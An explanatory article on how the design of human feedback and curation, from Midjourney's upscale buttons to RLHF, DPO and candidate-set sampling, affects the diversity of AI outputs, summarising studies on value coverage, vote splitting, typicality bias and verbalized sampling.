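# How the structure of human feedback and curation affects the diversity of AI outputs

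## Where people select AI outputs, and how diversity is measured

Generative AI systems can produce many answers to one request, and a person or a program then keeps a few and drops the rest. This step is called selection, or curation. It happens when a paid rater marks one chatbot answer as better than another, when someone saves one image out of four, and when a website puts the most-liked pictures at the top of a page. Developers train later models on what people kept, so the way selection is organised can make AI outputs more alike or help keep them varied.

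The image generator Midjourney is a useful case because much of the selecting there happens in public. A user types a prompt, gets a grid of four images, and chooses one to "upscale", or enlarge, with the buttons U1 to U4 under the grid. According to Midjourney's *Upscalers* help page, these buttons enlarged the image in early versions but since version 5 have only separated it from the other three. Only upscaled images go into JourneyDB, a dataset that researchers use to train and test other models. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this process with the prompt "butterfly going to the bathroom".

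Sun, Pan and colleagues (2023) built the *JourneyDB* dataset by downloading public images and their prompts from Midjourney's channel on the chat service Discord. It contains 4,692,751 images for about 1.73 million distinct prompts, or roughly 2.7 images per prompt. If Ferbach and colleagues are right that the dataset includes only upscaled images, a model trained on it sees the images users chose but not the alternatives they passed over.

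Developers still train models on those winners. *E-MMDiT* (2025) describes an image model whose 25 million training pairs include 4.4 million from JourneyDB. Its developers then continued training on synthetic images alone, because one of their sets of real photographs had blurred regions. *Single-Transformer Latent Diffusion* (2026) reports a text-to-image model trained from scratch on about 36 million pairs, about 4.3 million of them from JourneyDB. Choices that people made within seconds in 2023 can therefore still have a small influence on a model three years later.

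The same images can also reach other users directly. Midjourney is open by default, and any image a user makes may appear in its public gallery unless the user pays for a plan with a privacy mode, according to Midjourney's *Keeping Your Creations Private* page. Other people then make a second round of selections in the gallery. Midjourney's *Website Overview* explains that they can sort images by views called Random, Hot, Top and For You, like an image, or reuse it and its prompt in their own work.

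Four features of this path depend on design: the candidate set, the choosers, the rule that combines their choices, and repetition. The candidate set is the options a chooser sees at one time. Midjourney's grid has K = 4 candidates, but it could have two or twenty, and they could be close variants or quite different pictures. The chooser is the person who wrote the prompt when picking from the grid, but strangers also choose when they like images in the gallery. One user's pick needs no combining rule, while a "Top" page has to rank images across many visitors, and a training run merges the picks of many people into the behaviour of one model. A developer can train on selected outputs once or repeat this with each new model.

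Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, place such processes in the cycle of variation, selection and retention used in the study of cultural evolution. They point out that selection works at two levels, which researchers tend to conflate. Each creator filters their own options, and the independent choices of many creators together exert a selection pressure on the whole population of works.

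### From preferences to a trained model

Midjourney also collects choices deliberately. Before releasing version 8, the company asked users to compare two images and click the more beautiful one, or skip the pair if they were unsure. The options changed from round to round. Midjourney's *V8 Rating Party!* announcement told users that the images were meant to be plain and sometimes bad, and the *V8 Rating Party* post for the third round said the aim was now to learn what is good. For the last round, the company picked strongly different aesthetics to calibrate the feature that adapts the model to each user's taste.

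Preference data lists the options a person saw and the one they preferred. For a chatbot, a typical record contains a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, but no grade for either answer.

To get from wins to grades, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every output a score r and makes the chance of picking an output proportional to the exponential of its score. For two options A and B:

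P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Suppose A has score 2 and B has score 1. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72, people should pick A in 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 73% of comparisons. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the difference between scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. With K options, the denominator has K terms. If A appears in a grid with three images that each score 1, its chance of selection is 7.39 / (7.39 + 3 × 2.72), or 48%.

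Nobody observes the scores, so developers estimate them with a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a number. In Lambert's description, the network scores both answers in each record, and training adjusts it to reduce the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where r is the network's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns a score gap into a probability. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer is ahead by 1 point and 1.31 if it is behind by 1 point, so pairs scored in the wrong order change the network more. After training, the network can score outputs that no person has rated.

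Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these scores to change the generator itself. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) divide RLHF into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model, and optimising the generator against that model. They add that developers repeat these steps in practice. Their formal account assumes a single evaluator whose preferences fit one reward function, which is a large simplification when thousands of people supply the data.

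Optimising for reward alone could pull a model far from the one its developers began with. They therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − β × KL(new model, starting model)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from the old ones. The weight β sets how hard the penalty pulls back, and a larger β keeps the model closer to its start. This problem has an exact solution, the optimal policy ("policy" being the field's word for the model under training):

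new probability of y = starting probability of y × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here y is an output and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The effect on variety depends on β and the score gaps. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often, and their scores are 2 and 1. At β = 1, the trained model gives the better answer 73% of the time, the same share as the raters did in the example above. This rises to 88% at β = 0.5, and at β = 0.1 the second answer has less than one chance in 10,000. Two answers with equal scores keep their original ratio however small β is. Under the formula, then, variety is lost between answers that the reward model scores differently, and a tiny difference is enough if β is also tiny.

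*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which rearranges this formula to express the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities, then substitutes that expression into the Bradley–Terry model. Developers can then train the generator directly on the chosen and rejected answers, aiming at the same optimal policy without a separate reward model.

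Preference training is only one part of how companies now finish a language model. Lambert lists it alongside instruction tuning, which teaches a model the question-and-answer format, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. He associates preference training mainly with style and with tastes that are hard to quantify.

### Four kinds of diversity

Homogenisation is a fall in the variety of outputs, and it can refer to several kinds of variety. The simplest to test is variety among one model's repeated answers to the same request, for example by asking for a joke fifty times and counting the different jokes. Mode collapse is when a model concentrates its probability on a few outputs even though many others would be acceptable.

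Variety across models is different from variety within a single model, and a lack of it is called algorithmic monoculture. Suppose people ask two chatbots whether to get a cat or a dog. If one always answers "cat" and the other always answers "dog", each has collapsed to a single answer, but a user who tries both gets two suggestions. If both answer "cat" and "dog" equally often, each is as varied as the question allows, but the two chatbots are interchangeable.

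A third kind of diversity is variety across the works of many users. In an experiment by Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, summarised by Youngblood and colleagues, people invented a toy using a brick and a fan. The ideas of people working without AI were all unique. Of the ideas people had with ChatGPT, 94% shared overlapping concepts, and nine participants independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". In another experiment, Anderson, Shah and Kreminski found that each person's ideas were about as varied with ChatGPT as with a non-AI tool, but the group's ideas were more similar with ChatGPT. This similarity across users can arise because many people use the same model, even if nobody selects among its outputs.

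Youngblood and colleagues think much of the dispute over AI and creativity comes from confusing novelty with diversity. Novelty is how far a single work departs from what came before, while diversity is how much the works in a set differ from one another. An AI tool can make each story more original than its author would have managed alone and still make the stories more similar to one another.

Finally, outputs can vary in the values or viewpoints they express. Twenty essays on rent control can differ in every sentence and still all oppose it. Someone who wanted a range of arguments would call them homogeneous, even if a comparison of their wording showed high diversity.

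### Measuring it

Researchers have three common ways to measure diversity. For mean embedding distance, they turn each output into a vector, so that outputs with similar meanings lie close together, and average the distance over all pairs. For entropy, they sort outputs into categories and compute −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of outputs in each category. Entropy is zero when all outputs fall into one category and highest when the shares are equal. Coverage is the number of categories that contain at least one output.

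These can move in opposite directions. For example, suppose we have ten metaphors for time. Two metaphors built on the same image have distance 0, a river and a tide have distance 0.2 because both are water, and any other pair has distance 1.

| Ten metaphors for time | Coverage | Entropy (bits) | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 rivers, 5 thieves | 2 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 8 rivers, 1 thief, 1 wheel | 3 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
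| 5 rivers, 5 tides | 2 | 1.00 | 0.11 |

From the first row to the second, coverage rises while entropy falls. From the second to the third, entropy rises while the other two measures fall. If a paper reported only one column, either change could look like a gain or a loss in diversity, depending on the column.

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic measures of diversity with human judgment. Annotators saw 105 pairs of answers and judged whether a user would find the two meaningfully different. Embedding distance had a correlation of 0.78 with the majority verdict, and differences in vocabulary had a correlation of 0.63. The highest correlations, between 0.90 and 0.94, came from language models acting as judges after the researchers had told them what counts as a difference for that kind of task, such as a change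 of plot in a story. The study used only five prompts per kind of task, and all the answers came from one model, so the ranking of the measures is probably more reliable than the exact figures.

Jain and colleagues' preliminary experiments also give a reason for caution about entropy computed on tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. Earlier studies found that token entropy drops during preference training, but in these experiments the variety that users would notice did not necessarily collapse with it.

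How quality and diversity are measured also matters. When GPT-4o's answers were scored with a reward model and their diversity was measured by vocabulary, more diversity came with clearly lower quality. With checklists and judgements of difference suited to each task, most of that drop in quality disappeared, although more of it remained for open-weight models.

More variety is not always an improvement. Jain and colleagues sort requests into eight types, one of which is questions with a single correct answer, such as which Spanish-speaking country is the largest. Answers to these questions should not vary. When they made sampling more random or gave models general instructions to answer differently, the models produced an average of two distinct answers to such questions, at least one of which must be wrong. Embedding distance is a poor guide here, correlating at only 0.43 with the annotators'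 verdicts.

Other requests fall in between. A model asked for the number of divisors of 196 should always answer nine, but a student may well want to see a second way to find it. Answers about why Isaac Newton is famous can differ in emphasis but should not invent events. Requests for a riddle or a Mother's Day gift idea have no single correct answer, and a model that gives everyone the same response is less useful.

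## Which options people are shown

People can only choose among the options they are shown. If someone wants a photograph and Midjourney's grid holds four cartoons, their click shows which cartoon they prefer, but not that they wanted a photograph. Preference data for chatbots has the same limit. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If every candidate answer is secular, the data won't show that some people wanted a religious one, however many religious people take part.

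Comparisons between two secular answers cannot reveal how much a rater wants religious content. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater picks one answer over another depends on the gap between their scores. Suppose a rater's score for an answer is r = q + w × v, where q is how well written the answer is, v is 1 for a religious answer and 0 for a secular one, and w is how much the rater wants religious content. When both answers are secular, v is 0 for both, so w does not change the gap. Raters with w = 5 and w = −5 then produce the same data, and collecting more comparisons of this kind will never separate them.

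### What people prefer and what models write

Zhang and colleagues measured how often this problem arises with everyday requests. They surveyed 15,000 people through the polling company YouGov, with a nationally representative sample of 3,000 from each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom" and "Who were the Normans?", and picked one of four answers to each. One was the default answer from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The researchers chose the other three by hand from answers that the same model had written to express different values. Two came from opposite ends of a value dimension and the third was balanced.

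In 70% of the sets, the answers varied along one of two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and respect for authority, to secular-rational values, which put reason and individual choice first. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and a say in public life. On the first dimension, a secular-rational pick counted as 1, a balanced pick as 0.5 and a traditional pick as 0, and a person's score was the average of their picks. The second dimension was scored the same way, with self-expression as 1.

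The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and let them answer freely. GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced one and placed it on the same scale. In English, nearly all the models' averages fell in the quadrant for secular-rational and self-expression values. People's scores centred on the middle, but many people fell clearly into each of the four quadrants. Most of this variation was within countries, and the five national distributions looked similar.

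Zhang and colleagues took the lowest model score on each dimension and found that only 41% of people scored at or above both. The other 59% preferred, on average, answers more traditional or more survival-oriented than those of any of the 21 models.

The 41% figure probably underestimates how many people the models suit. Llama's default answer won 61% of picks in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Zhang and colleagues left all of these picks out of the main analysis because the default usually sat at the secular-rational or self-expression end, which gave that end two of the four places. But this also removed many choices in which people agreed with a model. When the picks are included, people's scores shift towards self-expression, but a sizeable group in every country still leans towards survival values, and the split between traditional and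 secular-rational stays even. So many people want answers that models seldom give, though it is uncertain how many.

The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, but less strongly than in English, and in Hindi some of them moved towards traditional and survival values. For example, when asked for an introduction to a paper on Wikipedia, the small model Llama 3.1 8B wrote about civic engagement and inclusivity when answering in English, and about free access, accuracy and saving time when answering in Hindi.

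### Why more randomness does not help

Raters rarely see more than four candidates, so a preference can enter the data only if one of those candidates expresses it. Zhang and colleagues define "coverage" as the share of candidate sets with at least one answer of a given kind. Averaged across the models, coverage was 15% for traditional answers and 30% for survival-oriented ones. Zhang and colleagues describe such answers as missing from 60–80% of sets, but these averages imply 85% for traditional answers and 70% for survival-oriented ones.

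Developers usually draw the candidates independently, at a temperature of 1. Temperature controls randomness. The model divides its score for each possible next token by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities, so a higher temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance. When Zhang and colleagues compared temperatures between 0 and 1, coverage did not rise steadily with temperature, so giving unlikely tokens a better chance may not bring out less common values.

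A likely reason is that a value is expressed by a whole answer, and a secular answer can be worded in thousands of ways. Extra randomness mostly changes the wording. For example, when GPT-4o answered the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" four times at temperature 1, all four answers began with "Of course!" and nearly all asked what was on the user's mind. Khan and Wester (2026), in *Seeing the Hivemind*, tried a temperature of 1.5 on a different model, Qwen2.5-7B. Its answers became more erratic but not consistently further from the model's typical answer.

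### Negatively correlated sampling

The models can write traditional answers when asked, but they seldom do so by default. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose negatively correlated sampling, in which having one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. Their version needs only a prompt:

1. A program sends the user's request to one model with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." It also asks for a marker at the start of each response.
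2. The model writes the first response.
3. The model writes the second with the first already in its context. Since the instruction asks for diverse values, a close copy is now less likely. The same applies to the third and fourth.
4. The program splits the text at the markers and shows the four responses to a rater.

The instruction raised coverage from 15% to 60% for traditional answers and from 30% to 53% for survival-oriented ones, although it mentions neither. For the procrastination prompt, one of GPT-4o's answers now offered to talk through the task, another suggested starting with five minutes of work, and a third defended slowing down to enjoy a conversation.

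Avoiding repeats cannot explain most of this gain. If 4% of a model's answers are traditional, four independent draws will include at least one traditional answer 15% of the time. If the model wrote just as many traditional answers but never put two in the same set, coverage would rise only to 4 × 4% = 16%. Avoiding repeats helps most when a kind of answer makes up a quarter of all draws. It would then raise coverage from 68% to 100%, a factor of about 1.5. Even that factor would raise coverage of traditional answers only from 15% to 22%. So the instruction must also make the model write traditional answers much more often, and the request for "diverse values" probably matters more than the negative correlation that gives the method its name.

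### What models learn from each kind of candidate set

Better coverage is useful only if training picks up the preferences it reveals. Zhang and colleagues tested this with prompts from PRISM, a dataset that Kirk and colleagues released in 2024. PRISM has 27,172 comparisons from 1,500 people, who talked to chatbots about values and controversial subjects. Its developers deliberately recruited varied raters and drew the first answers in each conversation from 21 different models. But they drew those answers independently, so the answers could still express similar values.

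The experiment kept the prompts and the chooser fixed and changed only the candidates. One version used independent answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, another used PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and the last used negatively correlated answers from the same Llama model. A GPT-4o judge picked the candidate that best expressed a target value, such as traditional values. The researchers then tried to teach two Llama models that preference in four ways:

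- **Prompt steering** puts ten example prompts and the preferred answers into the model's instructions.
- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the model to imitate the preferred answers.
- **DPO** trains it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, here after SFT.
- **Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO)** is a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a judge scores them, and training favours those that score above the group's average. This also followed SFT.

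The same judge then compared the adapted model's answers with the original model's. A win rate of 50% means that the adapted model expressed the target value no more strongly than before. These are the results for the 70B model with traditional values as the target:

| Method | One model, independent | 21 models, independent | One model, negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt steering | 50.5% | 51.6% | 58.5% |
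| SFT | 50.2% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
| SFT, then DPO | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 61.6% | 58.9% | 79.4% |

The one model with the diversity instruction outperformed the 21 models because the 21 tend to express similar values. Sampling from all of them varies the candidates' wording and length more than their values. When the judge found candidates equally traditional, the researchers picked a winner arbitrarily, so a set of similar answers could add mostly noise to the training data.

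The pattern held for nearly every combination of value, method and model. The smallest gains were for secular-rational values, where DPO reached 64% and 70% on the two models, perhaps because the models already wrote that way. The one exception was the smaller model steered towards survival values by prompt, which won 43% of comparisons when given negatively correlated examples and 49% when given PRISM's original ones.

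The GRPO results are harder to compare because the penalty weight β often differed between datasets. With independent candidates, training for survival or traditional values tended to collapse into refusals, and at low β some models trained on PRISM's answers replied "no" to almost everything. The researchers raised β to prevent this, which also kept those models closer to their starting point. For survival values on the 70B model, β was 0.4 with independent candidates and only 0.05 with negatively correlated ones. The DPO runs are a fairer comparison because β did not vary with the candidate set, and they show the same large advantage for negatively correlated candidates.

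### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues then used this method to collect human choices. Their Community Alignment dataset has 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them in languages other than English, from 3,603 people in the same five countries. In the first turn of each conversation, people saw three negatively correlated answers and one default answer. In later turns, all four were negatively correlated. The researchers told people to follow their own opinions and ignore what the company might want.

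At least ten people judged the candidate responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions differ on the same prompt. PRISM has only one person per prompt. The median participant completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, which helps researchers learn an individual's preferences. Participants explained their choice in 44% of comparisons.

The pool of people is still limited, since all participants needed some English to follow the instructions and most had a university education. Every candidate response also came from one model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, so the dataset cannot record a preference for an answer that this model would not write even when asked for variety.

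### How far the evidence goes

The training comparison shows that models can learn to give answers that GPT-4o classifies as traditional. On 120 pairs, GPT-4o's judgments matched the researchers' hand labels 86% of the time on the traditional dimension and 78% on the survival dimension. These errors matter little for comparing candidate sets, because GPT-4o both picked the winners and graded the results. But no human raters checked whether people with traditional values would prefer the adapted models.

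Zhang and colleagues also regard their positive result as weaker than their negative one. It is a serious failure if standard candidates cannot reveal preferences on two of the broadest dimensions of human values, but success on those dimensions does not show that the method works for humour, tone or political detail. The responses in their example candidate sets also differ in ways that fit neither dimension, such as whether to chat or get to work, but they did not test whether training captures these differences.

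A model asked for "diverse values" may also write caricatures. A religious person might find its religious answer as unhelpful as the secular one and pick whichever was better written. Zhang and colleagues cite studies that found language models produce overly uniform answers when they imitate demographic groups. In the survey, Americans chose Llama's ordinary answer more often than the three value-laden answers combined. They may share the values in the ordinary answer, or the other answers may have sounded forced, but the survey results don't show which.

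One way around this problem is to let people write the missing option. Before the main survey, Zhang and colleagues ran an exploratory study with small, unrepresentative samples of about 200 people in each country. Participants could describe a different answer if none of the candidates suited them, and for four prompts they wrote their preferred answer from scratch. The researchers used these texts to check which values mattered to people, and the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions stood out.

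### How the other candidates change an answer's score

Even when a set contains the answer someone wants, the other candidates can distort what a reward model learns. The Bradley–Terry model assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): adding a third option should not change the ratio between the chances of picking the first two. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows why this fails for text. Suppose half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats. If the options are "dog", "cat" and "feline", half should still pick "dog", and the cat lovers should divide between the other two. But a model that gives all three words equal scores predicts one third for each.

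This vote splitting can reverse a ranking. In an example from Xu and colleagues, 60% of people prefer one kind of answer and 40% prefer another. If people choose from two answers of the popular kind and one of the other, the two popular answers get 30% of the picks each and the other gets 40%. To match these shares, the reward model must score the less popular kind higher by ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.29. With one answer of each kind, the shares would be 60% and 40%, and the model would score the popular kind higher.

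Splitting each pick into pairs, with the winner set against each loser, does not solve this. Suppose 100 people each choose among two answers of a popular kind and one of an unpopular kind. The 60 who pick a popular answer each record one win over the unpopular kind, while the 40 who pick the unpopular answer each record two wins over the popular kind. The unpopular kind therefore leads by 80 wins to 60.

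Xu and colleagues derive how large a majority has to be to avoid this reversal. Let ζ be the share of the popular kind among the model's answers and K the number of candidates. The popular kind gets the higher score only if the share of people who prefer it is above

(ζ − ζ^K) / (1 − ζ^K − (1 − ζ)^K)

If 80% of the model's answers are of the popular kind, the threshold is 50% with two candidates, 60% with three and 66% with four, and it approaches 80% as the set grows. In the paper's simulations, where 60% of people preferred the popular kind, a model trained on pairs came to write almost only that kind, while training on larger sets led to almost only the unpopular kind. Nearly all variety disappeared in both cases, and the size of the candidate set determined which group of people got the answers they preferred.

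The same reversal occurred with a real reward model, using the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" About 70% of simulated raters preferred the informative answers from GPT-4 to the shorter ones from GPT-3.5. When each set had one answer from each model, the reward model agreed with the raters' choices about 70% of the time. When each set had three GPT-4 answers and one GPT-3.5 answer, it agreed less than half the time. The published results cover a single question and use GPT-4 to simulate the raters, so they show that the failure can happen in practice but not how common it is.

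Showing people only two answers at a time avoids vote splitting, but near-duplicates elsewhere in the dataset can still change how a reward model ranks answers. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove this for the standard way of fitting a reward model, which ranks answers by their average win rate against all the others. Adding copies changes that average. For example, suppose we have three descriptions of Paris, about romance, art and food. Romance beats each of the others 60% of the time, and art beats food 70% of the time. Romance has the best average, 60%, while art averages 55%. If we add two more descriptions of food that people like exactly as much as the first, and nobody's preferences change, romance still averages 60%, but art rises to (40 + 3 × 70) / 4 = 62.5% and takes first place.

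Procaccia and colleagues saw a reversal like this in a test with descriptions of Paris, where GPT-4o-mini both wrote the answers and simulated three types of rater. With the original data, romance got the highest reward, but after they added near-duplicates, art did. To solve this, they weight each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Near-duplicates together then get roughly the weight of one answer. With these weights, the rewards for the three topics barely changed when they added the duplicates. They do not claim to know how often duplicates cause problems in real datasets.

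*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) also reports a simulation in which adding one option changed which answer a model trained with RLHF gave. With two options, the model almost always gave the majority's favourite. When the data included a third, it almost always gave the less popular of the original two.

These distortions come from the fitting method, but people's preferences can also shift with the options they are shown. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes two such effects from consumer research. In the attraction effect, adding an option that is clearly worse than A, but not clearly worse than B, makes more people choose A. In the compromise effect, adding an extreme option makes a moderate one more appealing. For example, a 300-word answer could seem long beside a 50-word answer but reasonable when a 1,000-word answer is also shown. Weighting duplicates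 would not remove these effects, because people are choosing differently.

Negatively correlated sampling should reduce vote splitting because it produces fewer near-identical answers, but it cannot guarantee a balanced set. In Community Alignment, the default answer in the first turn may express the same values as one of the other three, so people who hold those values may still split their picks between the two.

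### What users see when they work with AI

Outside training, the options people see on the screen affect what they produce. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) asked 450 people to propose scientific hypotheses, such as why stars might be vanishing from the sky, and 1,800 people to write very short stories. Some worked alone, some edited a complete AI draft, and some received AI ideas but wrote the text themselves. The researchers measured diversity by the distance between embeddings of the finished texts.

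People who all edited drafts from the same model produced texts that were more alike than those of people working alone. People who received only ideas produced more diverse hypotheses, but slightly less diverse stories, than people working alone.

In a further experiment on the hypothesis tasks, people could decline the AI's help. Each group had 50 people, and the figures for diversity, quality and time are relative to people working without AI, who score 1:

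| What the AI offered | Share who accepted | Diversity | Quality | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A finished answer | 50% | 0.84 | 1.24 | 0.60 |
| A draft to edit | 53% | 0.94 | 1.03 | 0.79 |
| Ideas only | 67% | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The ideas kept the group's work varied, but human raters rated it slightly lower for quality, and people saved less time. Nguyen and colleagues did not test the effect of the number of suggestions separately. People who received ideas also had to write the text themselves, so their own wording and choices may account for the extra variety.

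In another version, the system picked at random from five models and a pool of personas, so different users could get quite different suggestions. This also raised diversity in most settings. The experiment changed models and personas together, and the personas may account for most of the increase. A persona instructs a model to write differently, much as the request for diverse values does, which could explain why the results were better than those from PRISM's 21 models.

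Another option is to tell users how common an answer is. Khan and Wester built a writing tool that asks a model the same question 12 times and maps the answers, with a yellow zone where they cluster. A slider lets users request text further from that zone. In a study of 16 people, most of whom used AI daily, participants first rated outputs without seeing the map. They rated the outputs furthest from the cluster more useful than ordinary ones (3.60 vs. 3.10 on a five-point scale) and more coherent (3.92 vs. 3.48). They also rated them more original, but that last difference could be due to chance because the study was so small.

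Participants saw the map only after these ratings, so the study does not show whether the map would change what people choose. It does suggest that such a map could backfire. Before hearing an explanation, only four of the 16 participants understood that the yellow zone marked common answers. Six thought it marked the best ones, and users who read it that way would favour common answers. Khan and Wester recommend labels that clearly distinguish "common" from "good".

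## Who does the choosing, and what human raters favour

A model trained on varied candidate answers can still lose variety if raters always pick the same kind. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters tend to do this because they like text that feels familiar, which the paper calls typicality bias. They cite earlier psychology findings that people come to like what they have encountered before and tend to judge easy-to-read text as truer and better. The bias would matter most for requests such as jokes, where many answers are equally good and familiarity can decide which one raters pick.

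### Do raters prefer predictable text?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured how typical an answer is using base models, which are language models trained to predict text but not trained on preferences. A base model gives a high probability to wording that resembles what people usually write. The answers came from HelpSteer, a dataset in which human raters scored each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores and checked whether raters found the more probable answer more helpful.

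On the whole, human raters favoured more typical answers. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model in which an answer's score rises by α for each unit of its average log-probability per token under a base model. They estimated α at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival would therefore win about 59% of the time. The estimates of α were slightly lower, at 0.46 to 0.49, when the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness.

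They also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets and scored them with five smaller base models. The preferred answer was the more probable one in roughly 54% to 62% of pairs. This is weaker evidence, because most of these datasets have no separate correctness scores, and in one of them, UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated the answers.

Equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A rambling or ungrammatical answer is both improbable and less helpful, even if every fact in it is right. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier work which found that the quality of generated text falls at both ends of the probability range. So although raters do favour typical text, part of the measured α probably reflects sensible judgments about quality.

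### How the bias would narrow a model

Suppose a reward model learns both the true quality q of an answer y and the raters' liking for typical text. If p₀(y) is the starting model's probability of the answer, the reward is

r(y) = q(y) + α × log p₀(y)

The optimal policy multiplies the starting probability by exp(r(y)/β). The typicality part of that factor is exp(α × log p₀(y)/β), which equals p₀(y) raised to the power α/β. Together with the starting probability, this gives

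new probability of y ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(q(y)/β)

For example, suppose the starting model tells one joke 60% of the time and another, equally good joke 40% of the time. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6. Since 0.6⁶ is 0.0467 and 0.4⁶ is 0.0041, the trained model tells the first joke about 92% of the time and the second about 8%. With β = 0.5, the exponent is 2 and the split is 69% to 31%.

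The α measured on HelpSteer applies to the average log-probability per token, but this formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so α must first be divided by the answer's length. For two answers of 100 tokens each, 0.57 becomes 0.0057. At β = 0.1, the exponent is then 1.057, and a 60–40 split becomes 61–39. For two answers of five tokens each, the same split becomes about 70–30. The direction of the effect in the derivation is right, but a bias of the measured size is probably too weak to make long answers collapse by itself unless β is very small.

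The researchers' own test of Tulu 3, a family of open models released with checkpoints from each stage of training, also suggests other causes. On a scale where 100% is maximum diversity, the base model's poems scored 45.4%. The score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and to 10.8% after DPO, so most of the loss came before the model learned from any preference pairs. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, review other studies with varying results. The largest drop came during supervised fine-tuning in some model families and during DPO in others. One study found that RLHF reduced diversity in summaries but made no meaningful difference when models followed general instructions.

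### Asking for several answers and their probabilities

Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no retraining, which they call verbalized sampling. A collapsed model asked for one joke about coffee gives its most typical joke. If the user instead asks it to "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities", the most typical response is a range of jokes. The user can also ask only for answers with a probability below some threshold, such as 0.10, and a lower threshold gives more varied answers.

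In one test, the researchers asked for stories beginning "Without a goodbye". With ordinary prompting, three stories all had a woman called Elara vanish, leaving one side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, one story was about an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, another about the last star going out, and a third about a DJ who collapses in the middle of a song.

Across poems, stories and jokes, the method raised embedding diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of ordinary prompting. For the last Tulu comparison, after DPO, it kept diversity at about 30% instead of 10.8%. Human raters also judged pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

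| Task | One answer per request | A list of answers | Answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the gain came from asking for a list. The probabilities seem to have helped more with poems and stories. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. The basic version of the method lowered quality somewhat, mostly in the smaller models. Writing several answers and using only one also takes more time and computing.

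Later work supports asking for many answers at once, but is less clear about whether asking for their probabilities helps. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports that one request for a distribution of travel destinations produced about 35 places, while 300 separate requests for a single destination produced two. A plain list without probabilities might have done as well. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the two approaches and found that verbalized sampling performed about the same as asking for all the answers, or worse. With GPT-4o and up to 50 answers per question, the plain request covered 90% of the possible answers, and a version with probabilities covered 84%. With the smaller Llama 8B, the version with probabilities was ahead by about one percentage point.

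The probabilities can also help predict how people's responses vary. In *CogGym* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated distributions were closer to human responses than ten repeated samples were, with a median divergence of 0.11 against 0.29 on text tasks. But predicting people's answers is a different task from writing varied ones. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) combined verbalized sampling with a method that puts some of the base model's layers back into the trained model. The combination gave more diversity than the prompt alone, so prompting doesn't seem to recover all the diversity that training suppressed.

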